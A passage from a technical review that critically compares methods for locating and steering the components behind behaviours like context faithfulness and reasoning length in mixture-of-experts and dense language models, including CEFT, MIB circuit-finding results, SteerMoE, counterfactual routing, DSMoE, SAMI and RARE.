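|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.8 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +2.7 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +1.5 | +2.4 |

CEFT did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, by an average of about 0.8 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent direction. But most of the individual differences are too small to interpret. NQ-Swap has only 1,000 test questions, so a score near 90% would typically vary by about a point with a different sample of questions, and Bai and colleagues report no repeated training runs. When Qwen3-32B marked OLMoE's answers for meaning, ESFT led on NQ-Swap, 93.6% to 92.4%, and CEFT led on ConfiQA, 91.5% to 90.8%.

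CEFT's advantage may come from training the routers rather than from choosing better experts. Its published procedure trains the routers, freezes everything except the chosen experts, and then continues training, with no step that restores the original routers. If the procedure was followed as published, the final model has both retuned routers and retrained experts, while the ESFT model has only retrained experts. CEFT would then have had an extra round of training on the task, and retuning the routers alone had already produced large gains.

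The two methods may also have trained different numbers of experts. CEFT selects a fixed number per layer, while ESFT uses a threshold, so its number varies with the routing. Bai and colleagues don't state ESFT's threshold or how many experts it selected. CEFT's count is also slightly unclear, because they report training eight experts per layer for the OLMoE results, which the published model sizes imply is about 0.8 billion parameters, but they report only 0.5 billion trained parameters, enough for about five experts per layer.

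The number of experts trained per layer can change the score by more than CEFT's average advantage. With CEFT in OLMoE, exact match on NQ-Swap was 87.5 with one trained expert per layer, 90.5 with eight and 88.1 with 32. On ConfiQA, the best result was 88.0 with 16 experts, compared with 87.1 with eight. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of experts and the same routers during training.

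Neither method was compared with a control that used random experts. *MoE-Sieve* adds small sets of trainable weights to the experts a router uses most. According to a summary of the paper, choosing experts at random with the same budget was about 2.5 percentage points worse. Ordinary routing counts therefore seem useful for choosing which experts to train. The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that retuning the router first adds at most a small further improvement.

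Even a clear win for CEFT would be only indirect evidence that the experts it tunes were responsible for the behaviour. An expert that runs on many tokens also receives many training updates, so tuning it can teach the model a new skill regardless of what the expert did before. In LoFiT's experiments, for instance, tuning random attention heads achieved most of the improvement.

### Learned masks and attribution on a common benchmark

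Models without a router allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can test learned masks and attribution scores on the same unmodified model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Each method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and gives the others the values they would carry on a contrasting prompt. Its measure of faithfulness is

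$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. (Faithfulness here means fidelity to the full model, not to a document.) A circuit that reproduces the full gap scores 1.

Two scores summarise the results across sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. If $f$ is 1.5 at every size, CPR is a high 1.5, but CMD is a poor 0.5.

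The next table compares CMD for the model-task pairs on which Mueller and colleagues could run a learned mask. The last column comes from a small model they trained to contain a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | GPT-2, names test | Qwen-2.5, names test | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
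|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution with averaged gradients (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG-inputs first overall and call the learned mask, UGS, competitive. The two were nearly level on the names test, and attribution was ahead on multiple choice. The mask was slightly better at finding the known circuit, but another version of gradient attribution scored higher than both, at 0.81. The comparison doesn't extend to larger models, because UGS needed too much memory to run on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, possibly because the compute it needs limited the number of prompts, and possibly because effects measured one at a time don't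 predict what happens when many connections change together.

Ranking whole components gave worse results than ranking connections, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes a circuit of components look large. The averaged-gradient method applied to components had a CMD of 0.18 to 0.27 on these three pairs.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) later combined the two approaches in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, using attribution scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning and then training the mask. On the same three model-task pairs, average CPR rose from 1.59 with attribution alone to 1.75. Averaging the trained mask's scores with three sets of attribution scores gave 1.83. But almost all of the mask's improvement came from GPT-2, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.37, while the two Qwen results hardly moved. Average CMD worsened slightly,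 from 0.03 to 0.04. Mondorf and colleagues report no mask trained from an ordinary starting point, so their results don't show how well mask training works without attribution.

A CPR of 2.37 also means that, averaged over sizes, the reduced model showed more than twice the full model's effect. It had kept connections that favour the right name and dropped others that oppose it. This is useful for finding helpful parts, but the reduced model doesn't work as the original does. A selector that changes the model in this way instead of explaining it therefore scores better on CPR but worse on CMD.

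*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined ranking by Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR scores in the competition. Another team did especially well on CMD by reserving a fixed share of each circuit for the connections with the most positive attribution scores and choosing the rest by absolute score. That improvement came from choosing more carefully among attribution scores, without training a mask. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default method.

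Attribution's good record depends partly on circuit size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower search that removes connections one by one and checks the model's performance each time. When limited to the size of ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four largest of the five models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to perform comparably. CPR and CMD can hide such failures because they give circuit sizes between 1% and 2% no more weight than sizes between 50% and 51%.

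Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, address both the weighting of sizes and the problem of backups. Their selector, JuntaLearner, has one trainable number per attention head. At each step it draws sets of heads, patches them with values from a contrasting prompt, and raises the numbers for the heads in the sets whose patching does the most damage. The sets start large, so that duplicated heads are likely to fall in the same set, then shrink to separate the heads within them.

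The method can also hold a sample of later heads at their normal values, which stops them from compensating. In GPT-2's names test, patching had given the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the primary heads they back up only 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different choices of heads to hold fixed, they found effects of 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

They then tested the rankings in the unmodified model on new prompts, without holding any heads fixed. One measure, kill, is the damage from patching a circuit as a share of the damage from patching every head. Another, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

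$$\text{Net} = \min(1, \text{Kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\max(0, \text{Kill}_j)$$

where $T$ is the set of other tasks. If patching ten heads removes 90% of the effect on the names test and an average of 30% on the other tasks, net is 0.6. The summary score across sizes gives more weight to small circuits.

On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner scored higher on average than EAP-IG on kill and net, and did at least as well as patching each head exactly. It also beat the method of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another learned ranking. On the public MIB test data, it beat that method's circuits on kill, net and CMD, but this claim does not extend to CPR, which rewards overshooting. JuntaLearner has an advantage on kill because it is trained directly to find sets of heads whose patching does damage. The result on net is more convincing, since its training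 never penalises damage to other tasks.

A method that trains a selector can still explain the original model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the trained numbers only to rank heads, and their evidence for the ranking comes from interventions on the original model. The objection that training changes the model applies to Router Lens but not to their work, because Router Lens keeps its trained selector in place during the test.

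### The missing controls

Bai and colleagues could run the same kind of test by restoring OLMoE's original routers and masking first the chosen experts, then a comparison group that those routers select equally often. As with net, they should subtract the damage each masking does to short-answer questions without a document. If the remaining damage is larger for the chosen experts, the original model needs them for documents. If it isn't, forcing the chosen experts on would still show whether they could help.

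To separate faithfulness from format, a researcher would need to retune another router. They could train it on short-answer questions without documents, or on NQ-Swap with each question given a different question's document and the altered answer kept as the target. In the second case, the model could not read the answer in the document or recall it from memory, so it could learn little except that answers are short names of a suitable type. The researcher would then test the router on NQ-Swap with the correct documents restored.

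If exact match rose from 28.1 to 60 with the shuffled-document router, compared with 76.4 with the ordinary one, about two-thirds of the gain would be achievable without learning to use the document. The same control would help identify the components behind context faithfulness. An expert would be worth testing in the original model if only the ordinary router selected it more often after training, but would be a poor candidate if both routers did.

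## Whether the components can be strengthened without extra supervision

A researcher can strengthen a component by making the model use it more often, by scaling up its output, or by changing its weights so that it does its job better. Context-faithful expert fine-tuning, the method of Bai and colleagues, changes the weights and needs labelled answers. The first two approaches can avoid that training, but they help only if the component already does something useful. Forcing the original model to use a chosen expert would test whether that expert can help with a behaviour. If it does, the same change strengthens the behaviour without retraining.

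A method can also find its components without labelled answers but then use labelled answers to decide how many components to change, or by how much. Those labels are still supervision, even if the method never trains on them.

### Forcing experts on or off

SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, edits the router's scores on every token. It converts the scores to log-probabilities, $s$, which puts them on the same scale in every layer. To force expert $e$ on or off, it then sets

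$$s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \quad \text{(on)}, \qquad s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon \quad \text{(off)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. The router picks its top *k* and computes their weights from the edited scores in the usual way.

Suppose the router in the toy layer gives experts A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the layer runs the two most probable experts, weighted in proportion to their probabilities. Forcing C on puts it just above A, so C and A run with about half the weight each, and the margin rises from 1 to about 2. Forcing A off makes B and C run instead, with a third of the weight on C, and the margin rises to 1.67. A was helping, but its replacement C helps more, so a gain from switching an expert off doesn't show that the expert was harmful.

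Fayyaz and colleagues recommend switching experts off rather than forcing them on. A forced expert runs on every token, including the many where it isn't useful, while a model that loses an expert can still route tokens to the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, fluency dropped much sooner as they forced more experts on than as they switched more off.

The evaluation used five sets of questions about documents. In FaithEval-Inconsistent, several documents give conflicting answers and the model has to point out the conflict. In FaithEval-Unanswerable, the sentence with the answer is missing and the model has to reply "unanswerable". The other three contain false statements that the model has to accept. MCTest, a multiple-choice reading test, is the control. The table gives accuracy before and after steering.

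| Model | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
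| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

Accuracy rose in 25 of the 30 comparisons, and the average gain across all 30 was 7.2 points, which is substantial for a method that changes no weights. Mixtral had the largest gain, 27 points on MQuAKE, but it lost 21 points on the unanswerable questions. This pattern could mean that it had become more likely to take an answer from the document, whether or not the document contained one. Four of the other five models improved on the unanswerable questions, so the problem isn't general.

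MCTest is also a weak check on side effects, because its questions come with a passage and SteerMoE switches off experts that run more often without one. Any damage would be more likely to appear on questions that the model has to answer from memory.

For faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues compare only one other way of choosing experts, the log-odds ratio, and the experts it selected made almost no difference. With experts chosen by risk difference, the gain on MQuAKE grew from 5 points with 100 experts turned off to 16 with 500. They report a control with random experts only for their safety experiment, where changing 100 random experts had no effect. Changing selected experts can also weaken a model's safe behaviour.

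### Moving the expert budget

Counterfactual routing, which Hu and colleagues built on Counterfactual Expert Impact (CEI), keeps the total number of running experts about the same but distributes them differently across layers. If $R_l$ is a layer's ratio of sensitivity on hard tokens to sensitivity on easy ones, the layer runs

$$k_l = \text{round}\left(K \cdot \frac{R_l}{\sum_j R_j}\right)$$

experts per token, where $K$ is the normal total over all layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so $K$ is 384. A layer with twice the average ratio would run 16 experts, and one with a quarter of the average would run 2.

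Within each layer, the method picks the experts with the highest values of

$$\text{score}_i = g_i(x) + 0.1 \times \text{CEI}_i$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ on the current token, and the CEI scores are rescaled so that the lowest in the layer is 0 and the highest is 1.

In Qwen3, the router's probabilities add up to 1 over 128 experts, so they average about 0.008. The highest-scoring expert gets a bonus about 13 times that average, so it will run on nearly every token unless several others have similar bonuses. Hu and colleagues, however, describe the bonus as a subtle guide that affects the choice only when the router is uncertain. The rescaling also gives one expert in every layer the full bonus, even if removing any expert in that layer would make hardly any difference.

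The main result is an average gain of 3.1 percentage points across three models and six scores for factual accuracy. The average rose from 48.0 to 50.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 33.6 to 35.5 in GPT-OSS-20B. Two of the 18 results account for half of the total improvement. Both are DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and they rose from 29.1 to 45.9 and from 31.9 to 43.6.

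Hu and colleagues also chose the multiplier of 0.1 using a held-out part of TruthfulQA, after finding that values of 0.3 or more disrupted the model's syntax. On the two datasets not used to choose it, FACTOR and TriviaQA, the average gain was about 1.5 points.

An ablation in Qwen3 suggests that the choice of experts matters more than the number in each layer. Changing only the layer budgets raised the average by 0.4 points, adding only the CEI bonus raised it by 1.3, and doing both raised it by 1.9. On TruthfulQA, the combined method with the normal amount of compute did better than running 12 experts in every layer. General ability changed little on average, though accuracy on school mathematics fell from 20.0% to 17.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 36.2% to 34.6% in GPT-OSS-20B.

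The control is less informative because it doesn't show whether CEI picks the right experts to promote. Activating random experts within the same budget lowered the averages by 2.6 to 4.0 points, which shows only that the router's choices are better than random ones. Testing CEI's choices would require keeping the budgets and the bonus but shuffling the CEI scores among the experts in each layer.

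Even if CEI picks the right experts, it strengthens recall of facts from training, which could make a model less faithful to context. For example, a model that recalls more strongly that Apple developed the iPod might be less likely to follow a document that says Google did. Hu and colleagues did not test questions with altered documents.

### Multiplying the router's weights

RICE, the method of Mengru Wang and colleagues, increases the weights of two experts that run on the marker for the start of reasoning. They developed it on very large reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and reported better results in mathematics and science. Do and colleagues compared RICE with a method of their own, Domain Steering Mixture of Experts (DSMoE), which multiplies the router's value $w_j$ for each of its subject experts:

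$$\tilde w_j = \alpha\, w_j$$

$w_j$ can be either a weight or a raw score. Raw scores, unlike weights, can be negative, and multiplying a score of −1 by 3 makes the expert less likely to run.

The next table gives average accuracy in mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The fine-tuned models had extra trainable weights equal to 2.7% of the model's parameters.

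| Model | Unmodified | RICE | Fine-tuned | DSMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.8 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

DSMoE had the best average in every model. However, its large gain in GPT-OSS-120B probably has little to do with finding chemistry or biology experts. The unmodified model scored 50.2% in chemistry, compared with 78.0% with RICE, 79.8% after fine-tuning and 79.2% with DSMoE. Three different changes brought the model to almost the same level, so they may all have fixed the same problem, such as incomplete or wrongly formatted answers.

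The results also depend heavily on how many experts are steered. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on biology was 76.4% without steering. It rose to 78.7% with 20 experts steered, but fell to 73.6% with 5, 73.3% with 10 and 74.1% with 50. Do and colleagues recommend steering about 1% of a model's experts, which is about 8 of this model's 768, but steering 5 or 10, the closest numbers they tested, lowered accuracy. The 78.7% in their main results is the best score from this search, on the same benchmark. A user who couldn't check any answers might easily choose a number that makes the model worse.

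Testing the same experts on other benchmarks gives fairer evidence. On GPQA Diamond, average accuracy rose by 4.8 to 27.1 points in the four models, while RICE lowered it in three of them. Some of these gains come from very few questions. The rise in biology from 68.4% to 73.7% in Qwen3-30B-Instruct is one more correct answer out of 19. As in their single-expert experiment, Do and colleagues did not compare these experts with random ones.

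### Shortening a model's reasoning

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) applied SteerMoE's rule to reasoning in newer models. They divided the models' reasoning into sentences or clauses and had GPT-5.5 label each as planning, execution (deriving a new result), restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They then looked for experts that run more often during one of these behaviours than in the text as a whole. They used development questions, separate from the test questions, to choose which experts to change and how many.

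Steering shortened the output in all 16 combinations of four models, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6, and four sets of questions, by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy fell in only two combinations, by at most half a point. Applying the same change to an equal number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 and often lowered accuracy. Instructing the models to reason concisely shortened the output less than steering did in every case.

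The comparison with random experts is better than most in this literature, but it still favours the chosen experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng selected the best of several configurations and then used its settings for the random experts. A stricter control would also select the best of several random sets on the development questions.

Every winning configuration switched off planning experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off 200 planning experts shortened the output on 100 mathematics problems by 22%. Switching off reflection experts lengthened the output by 5%, even though much of the excess reasoning consists of rechecking an answer. Switching off execution experts either lengthened it by 52% or, with a stronger intervention, reduced accuracy to 40%. The behaviour during which an expert runs most often therefore poorly predicts the effect of switching it off.

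Wang, Fayyaz and Peng explain the result by noting that each new round of checking begins with a plan, such as trying another method. They took 314 points in Qwen3.6's reasoning after its first answer and generated the next passage from each, with and without steering, using the same random seed. Without steering, the first plan was to try a new approach in 23 cases and to wrap up in another 23. With the planning experts off, it was to try a new approach in 11 cases and to wrap up in 68.

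In another test, they steered only the part of the reasoning after the first answer. This reproduced the whole effect and raised accuracy on 100 problems from 84% to 97%. The unsteered model may have lost some correct answers by switching to a different answer or running out of tokens.

These results concern weakening a behaviour. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also tried forcing on the experts associated with a behaviour, but this did not reliably improve accuracy. They conclude that the router has more control over how much the model computes than over whether its answer is right. The finding fits the preference in SteerMoE for switching experts off, and it suggests that using a skill's experts more may not improve the skill.

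### Rerouting by optimisation during use

The steering methods so far fix their changes in advance, searching over a few settings but optimising nothing while the model answers. Test-time rerouting optimises at that stage. According to Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, C3PO (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) uses reference examples to optimise the mixture of experts for a test question. It does not change the model's stored weights, but it needs reference examples with known correct answers.

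*Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) needs no reference answers or other labels. It adds small values to the router's scores and adjusts them to reduce the model's prediction loss on the prompt and the text the model has written so far. This is still a small amount of training, because gradient descent fits new values for each text.

Lowering a label-free objective, such as the loss on existing text, does not necessarily improve the behaviour the researcher wants, such as context faithfulness. If the prompt contains the sentence about Google and the iPod, routing that predicts the sentence better may not help the model answer from it. If the model has already written "Apple", lowering the loss on its own words favours the routing that produced the mistake.

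### Scaling attention heads

In models without a router, a researcher can multiply the outputs of chosen heads. Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI), the method of Su and colleagues, uses a single number, $s$, for all of them:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h \notin S} a_h + s\sum_{h \in S} a_h$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $S$ is the chosen set. Suppose one head adds 2 to the margin in favour of the document's answer, and everything else together subtracts 2.5. The margin is then −0.5, so the model gives the memorised answer. Multiplying the head's output by 1.4 adds another 0.8, which raises the margin to 0.3 and changes the model's answer to the document's. The multiplication also magnifies everything else the head writes, useful or not.

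Su and colleagues used SAMI to improve reasoning on GSM8K. They averaged the residual stream over the first 100 test questions, without using the answers, and chose the five heads whose outputs were closest in direction to that average. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.4 raised accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 84.61% to 85.44%, and multiplying those of five heads in Gemma-7B by 1.2 raised it from 54.36% to 56.71%. Results on commonsense questions and programming rose or fell by less than two points.

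The test has 1,319 questions, so the gains amount to 11 and 31 more correct answers. Su and colleagues found the multipliers by grid search, and a search over several values can produce gains of this size partly by luck. They report a comparison only with the unscaled model, which doesn't show whether scaling five random heads would do as well.

The evidence also doesn't establish that the five heads are a reasoning module. The average had no contrasting prompts subtracted from it, so it includes whatever mathematics questions share with all other text. Heads that write this shared part would score well even if they had no special role in reasoning.

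A very large multiplier can strengthen the association a component carries but make the model's answer worse. When Su and colleagues multiplied the heads they associated with San Francisco by 10,000 and asked for five cities in California, the model named Los Angeles and then repeated an entry for San Francisco. Scaling the heads behind context faithfulness might similarly make a model repeat the document instead of answering the question.

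### Improving the weights

Scaling a head is mathematically the same as multiplying some of its weights, so SAMI could be stored as a permanent change to the model. That wouldn't make the head more accurate. If the head copies the wrong name from a document, a larger multiplier increases the wrong name's effect on the output. Correcting the mistake requires changing what the head or expert computes, and none of the label-free or nearly label-free methods above does this.

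A researcher could continue training only the chosen experts on next-word prediction, using documents without questions. This needs no answer labels, but it would train the experts to predict documents, not to rely on a document over memory. Training that reliance requires a signal that distinguishes answers faithful to the document from memorised ones.

For context faithfulness, that signal may be easy to produce. A program can replace "Apple" with "Google" in a document about the iPod, which makes "Google" the correct answer to the question that the document used to answer with "Apple". Nobody has to write a new label, but the program still needs the original answer in order to replace the right words.

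Another option is to generate answers with context-aware decoding, which made OLMoE more faithful without training, and then train the chosen experts to reproduce those answers under ordinary decoding. This would need no reference answers, but it would still require training, and the experts would also learn any mistakes in the generated answers. Neither approach has been compared here with CEFT, so it is unknown whether either could match supervised training.

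### How much supervision each method needs

The next table separates the data that each method uses to find components from the data it uses to choose its settings.

| Method | What changes | To find the components | To choose the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE | Experts forced on or off | Questions with and without documents | Task performance and fluency |
| Counterfactual routing | Experts per layer, and a bonus for some | 1,000 tokens of web text | Part of TruthfulQA |
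| RICE | Weights of two experts | The model's own reasoning | Accuracy in mathematics |
| DSMoE | Weights of subject experts | Question texts and gradients | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
| Reasoning steering | Experts switched off | Sentences labelled by GPT-5.5 | Development questions with answers |
| SAMI | Outputs of chosen heads | 100 question texts | Grid search |
| CEFT | Weights of routers and experts | Thousands of labelled answers | Labelled answers |

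Most of these methods need far less labelled data than CEFT, and they use it only to pick one or two numbers. But when a researcher tries many settings on a small labelled set, the accuracy of the best one can be overstated. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy typically varies by 4 points. If ten settings were all equally good and their results independent, the best would look about 6 points better than it was. The bias is usually smaller because the settings are tested on the same questions, but many of the gains reported for these methods are only one to four points. Separate test questions, which Wang, Fayyaz and Peng used, remove this bias.

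Counterfactual routing comes closest to working without labels on a new model, because Hu and colleagues used the same multiplier of 0.1 throughout. It also slightly improved factual accuracy in a model with 105 billion parameters without further adjustment. SteerMoE has no comparable default. For faithfulness, it switches off between 50 and 500 experts and forces on up to 10, depending on the model. A user without labelled questions would have to guess these numbers, and the DSMoE results show how easily a wrong guess can lower accuracy.

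### Inferring the location from a successful change

Strengthening a component may improve a behaviour even if the component was not originally responsible for it. Early evidence for this came from experiments on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers that activation patching had linked to a fact with the layers where changing the weights most successfully replaced that fact. The patching results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. A later layer can overwrite what an earlier one supplies, so an edit can succeed at a layer where the model never stored the fact.

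The edits in such experiments may not have been good enough to reveal the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, addressed this by optimising the edit at each location. They found that the best edits at random attention heads could be as effective as edits at heads chosen by an attribution method. Their example concerned truthfulness, and it doesn't show that every location is equally good for every behaviour. But a successful edit is, on its own, little evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. LoFiT's results with random heads also suggest this.

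Both studies used models without a router, and both allowed the edit to write new information. SteerMoE can only choose among existing experts, so it has less freedom to produce a behaviour from scratch, and a success with it is somewhat better evidence about the experts. But it would still be wrong to credit the gain in the toy layer to removing A, because the margin improved when C replaced it.

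*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes behaviour while leaving the router's choices as they are. It starts from representation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to encourage a behaviour. In an MoE model, the added vector can also change which experts run. Keeping the original routing raised the average success rate of four existing steering methods on Mixtral from 9.5% to 51.8%, so the unplanned rerouting had evidently undone much of the intended change.

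RARE prevents this by removing the part of the vector that the router can detect. If $R$ is the router's weight matrix and $u$ is the steering vector, it adds $\Pi u$, where $\Pi$ is a projection for which

$$R\,(h + \Pi u) = R\,h$$

For example, if a router uses only the first number in a hidden state, a steering vector of (0.5, 2) becomes (0, 2). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions and the router scores 128 experts, so at least 1,920 dimensions remain free for steering. Steering could still affect routers in later layers, so RARE restores the original scores at the layers where they would otherwise change most.

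RARE raised average accuracy on one form of TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6% across six MoE models. It also raised the success rate for making a model adopt a new fact from 16.8% to 96.3%. Like the other methods, RARE needs some supervision, in the form of contrasting examples to construct the vector and a validation set to choose its strength.

Zhang and colleagues argue that routing mainly follows the content of a question, and that the same experts can take part in different behaviours. When they changed requests so that the model would refuse them, the distribution of expert use shifted by only 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, where 0 means no change. Switching from coding to translation changed the routing much more. If this holds for documents, it adds to the doubt about whether a high risk difference reflects use of a passage or only its subject matter.

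The argument doesn't rule out that some experts matter for a particular behaviour. A measure averaged over the whole distribution would barely change if only a few experts changed, and SteerMoE shows that changing which experts are selected can alter behaviour substantially. RARE shows that the same kind of control is possible without changing the selection at the edited layers. Because both methods work, success with either can't establish where the unmodified model produces the behaviour.

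A more informative experiment would give random components the same advantages as the chosen ones. For context faithfulness, a researcher could draw many random sets of experts that run as often as SteerMoE's set and tune the number and direction of the changes for each on the same development questions. The researcher could then compare the best random set with SteerMoE on new altered documents.
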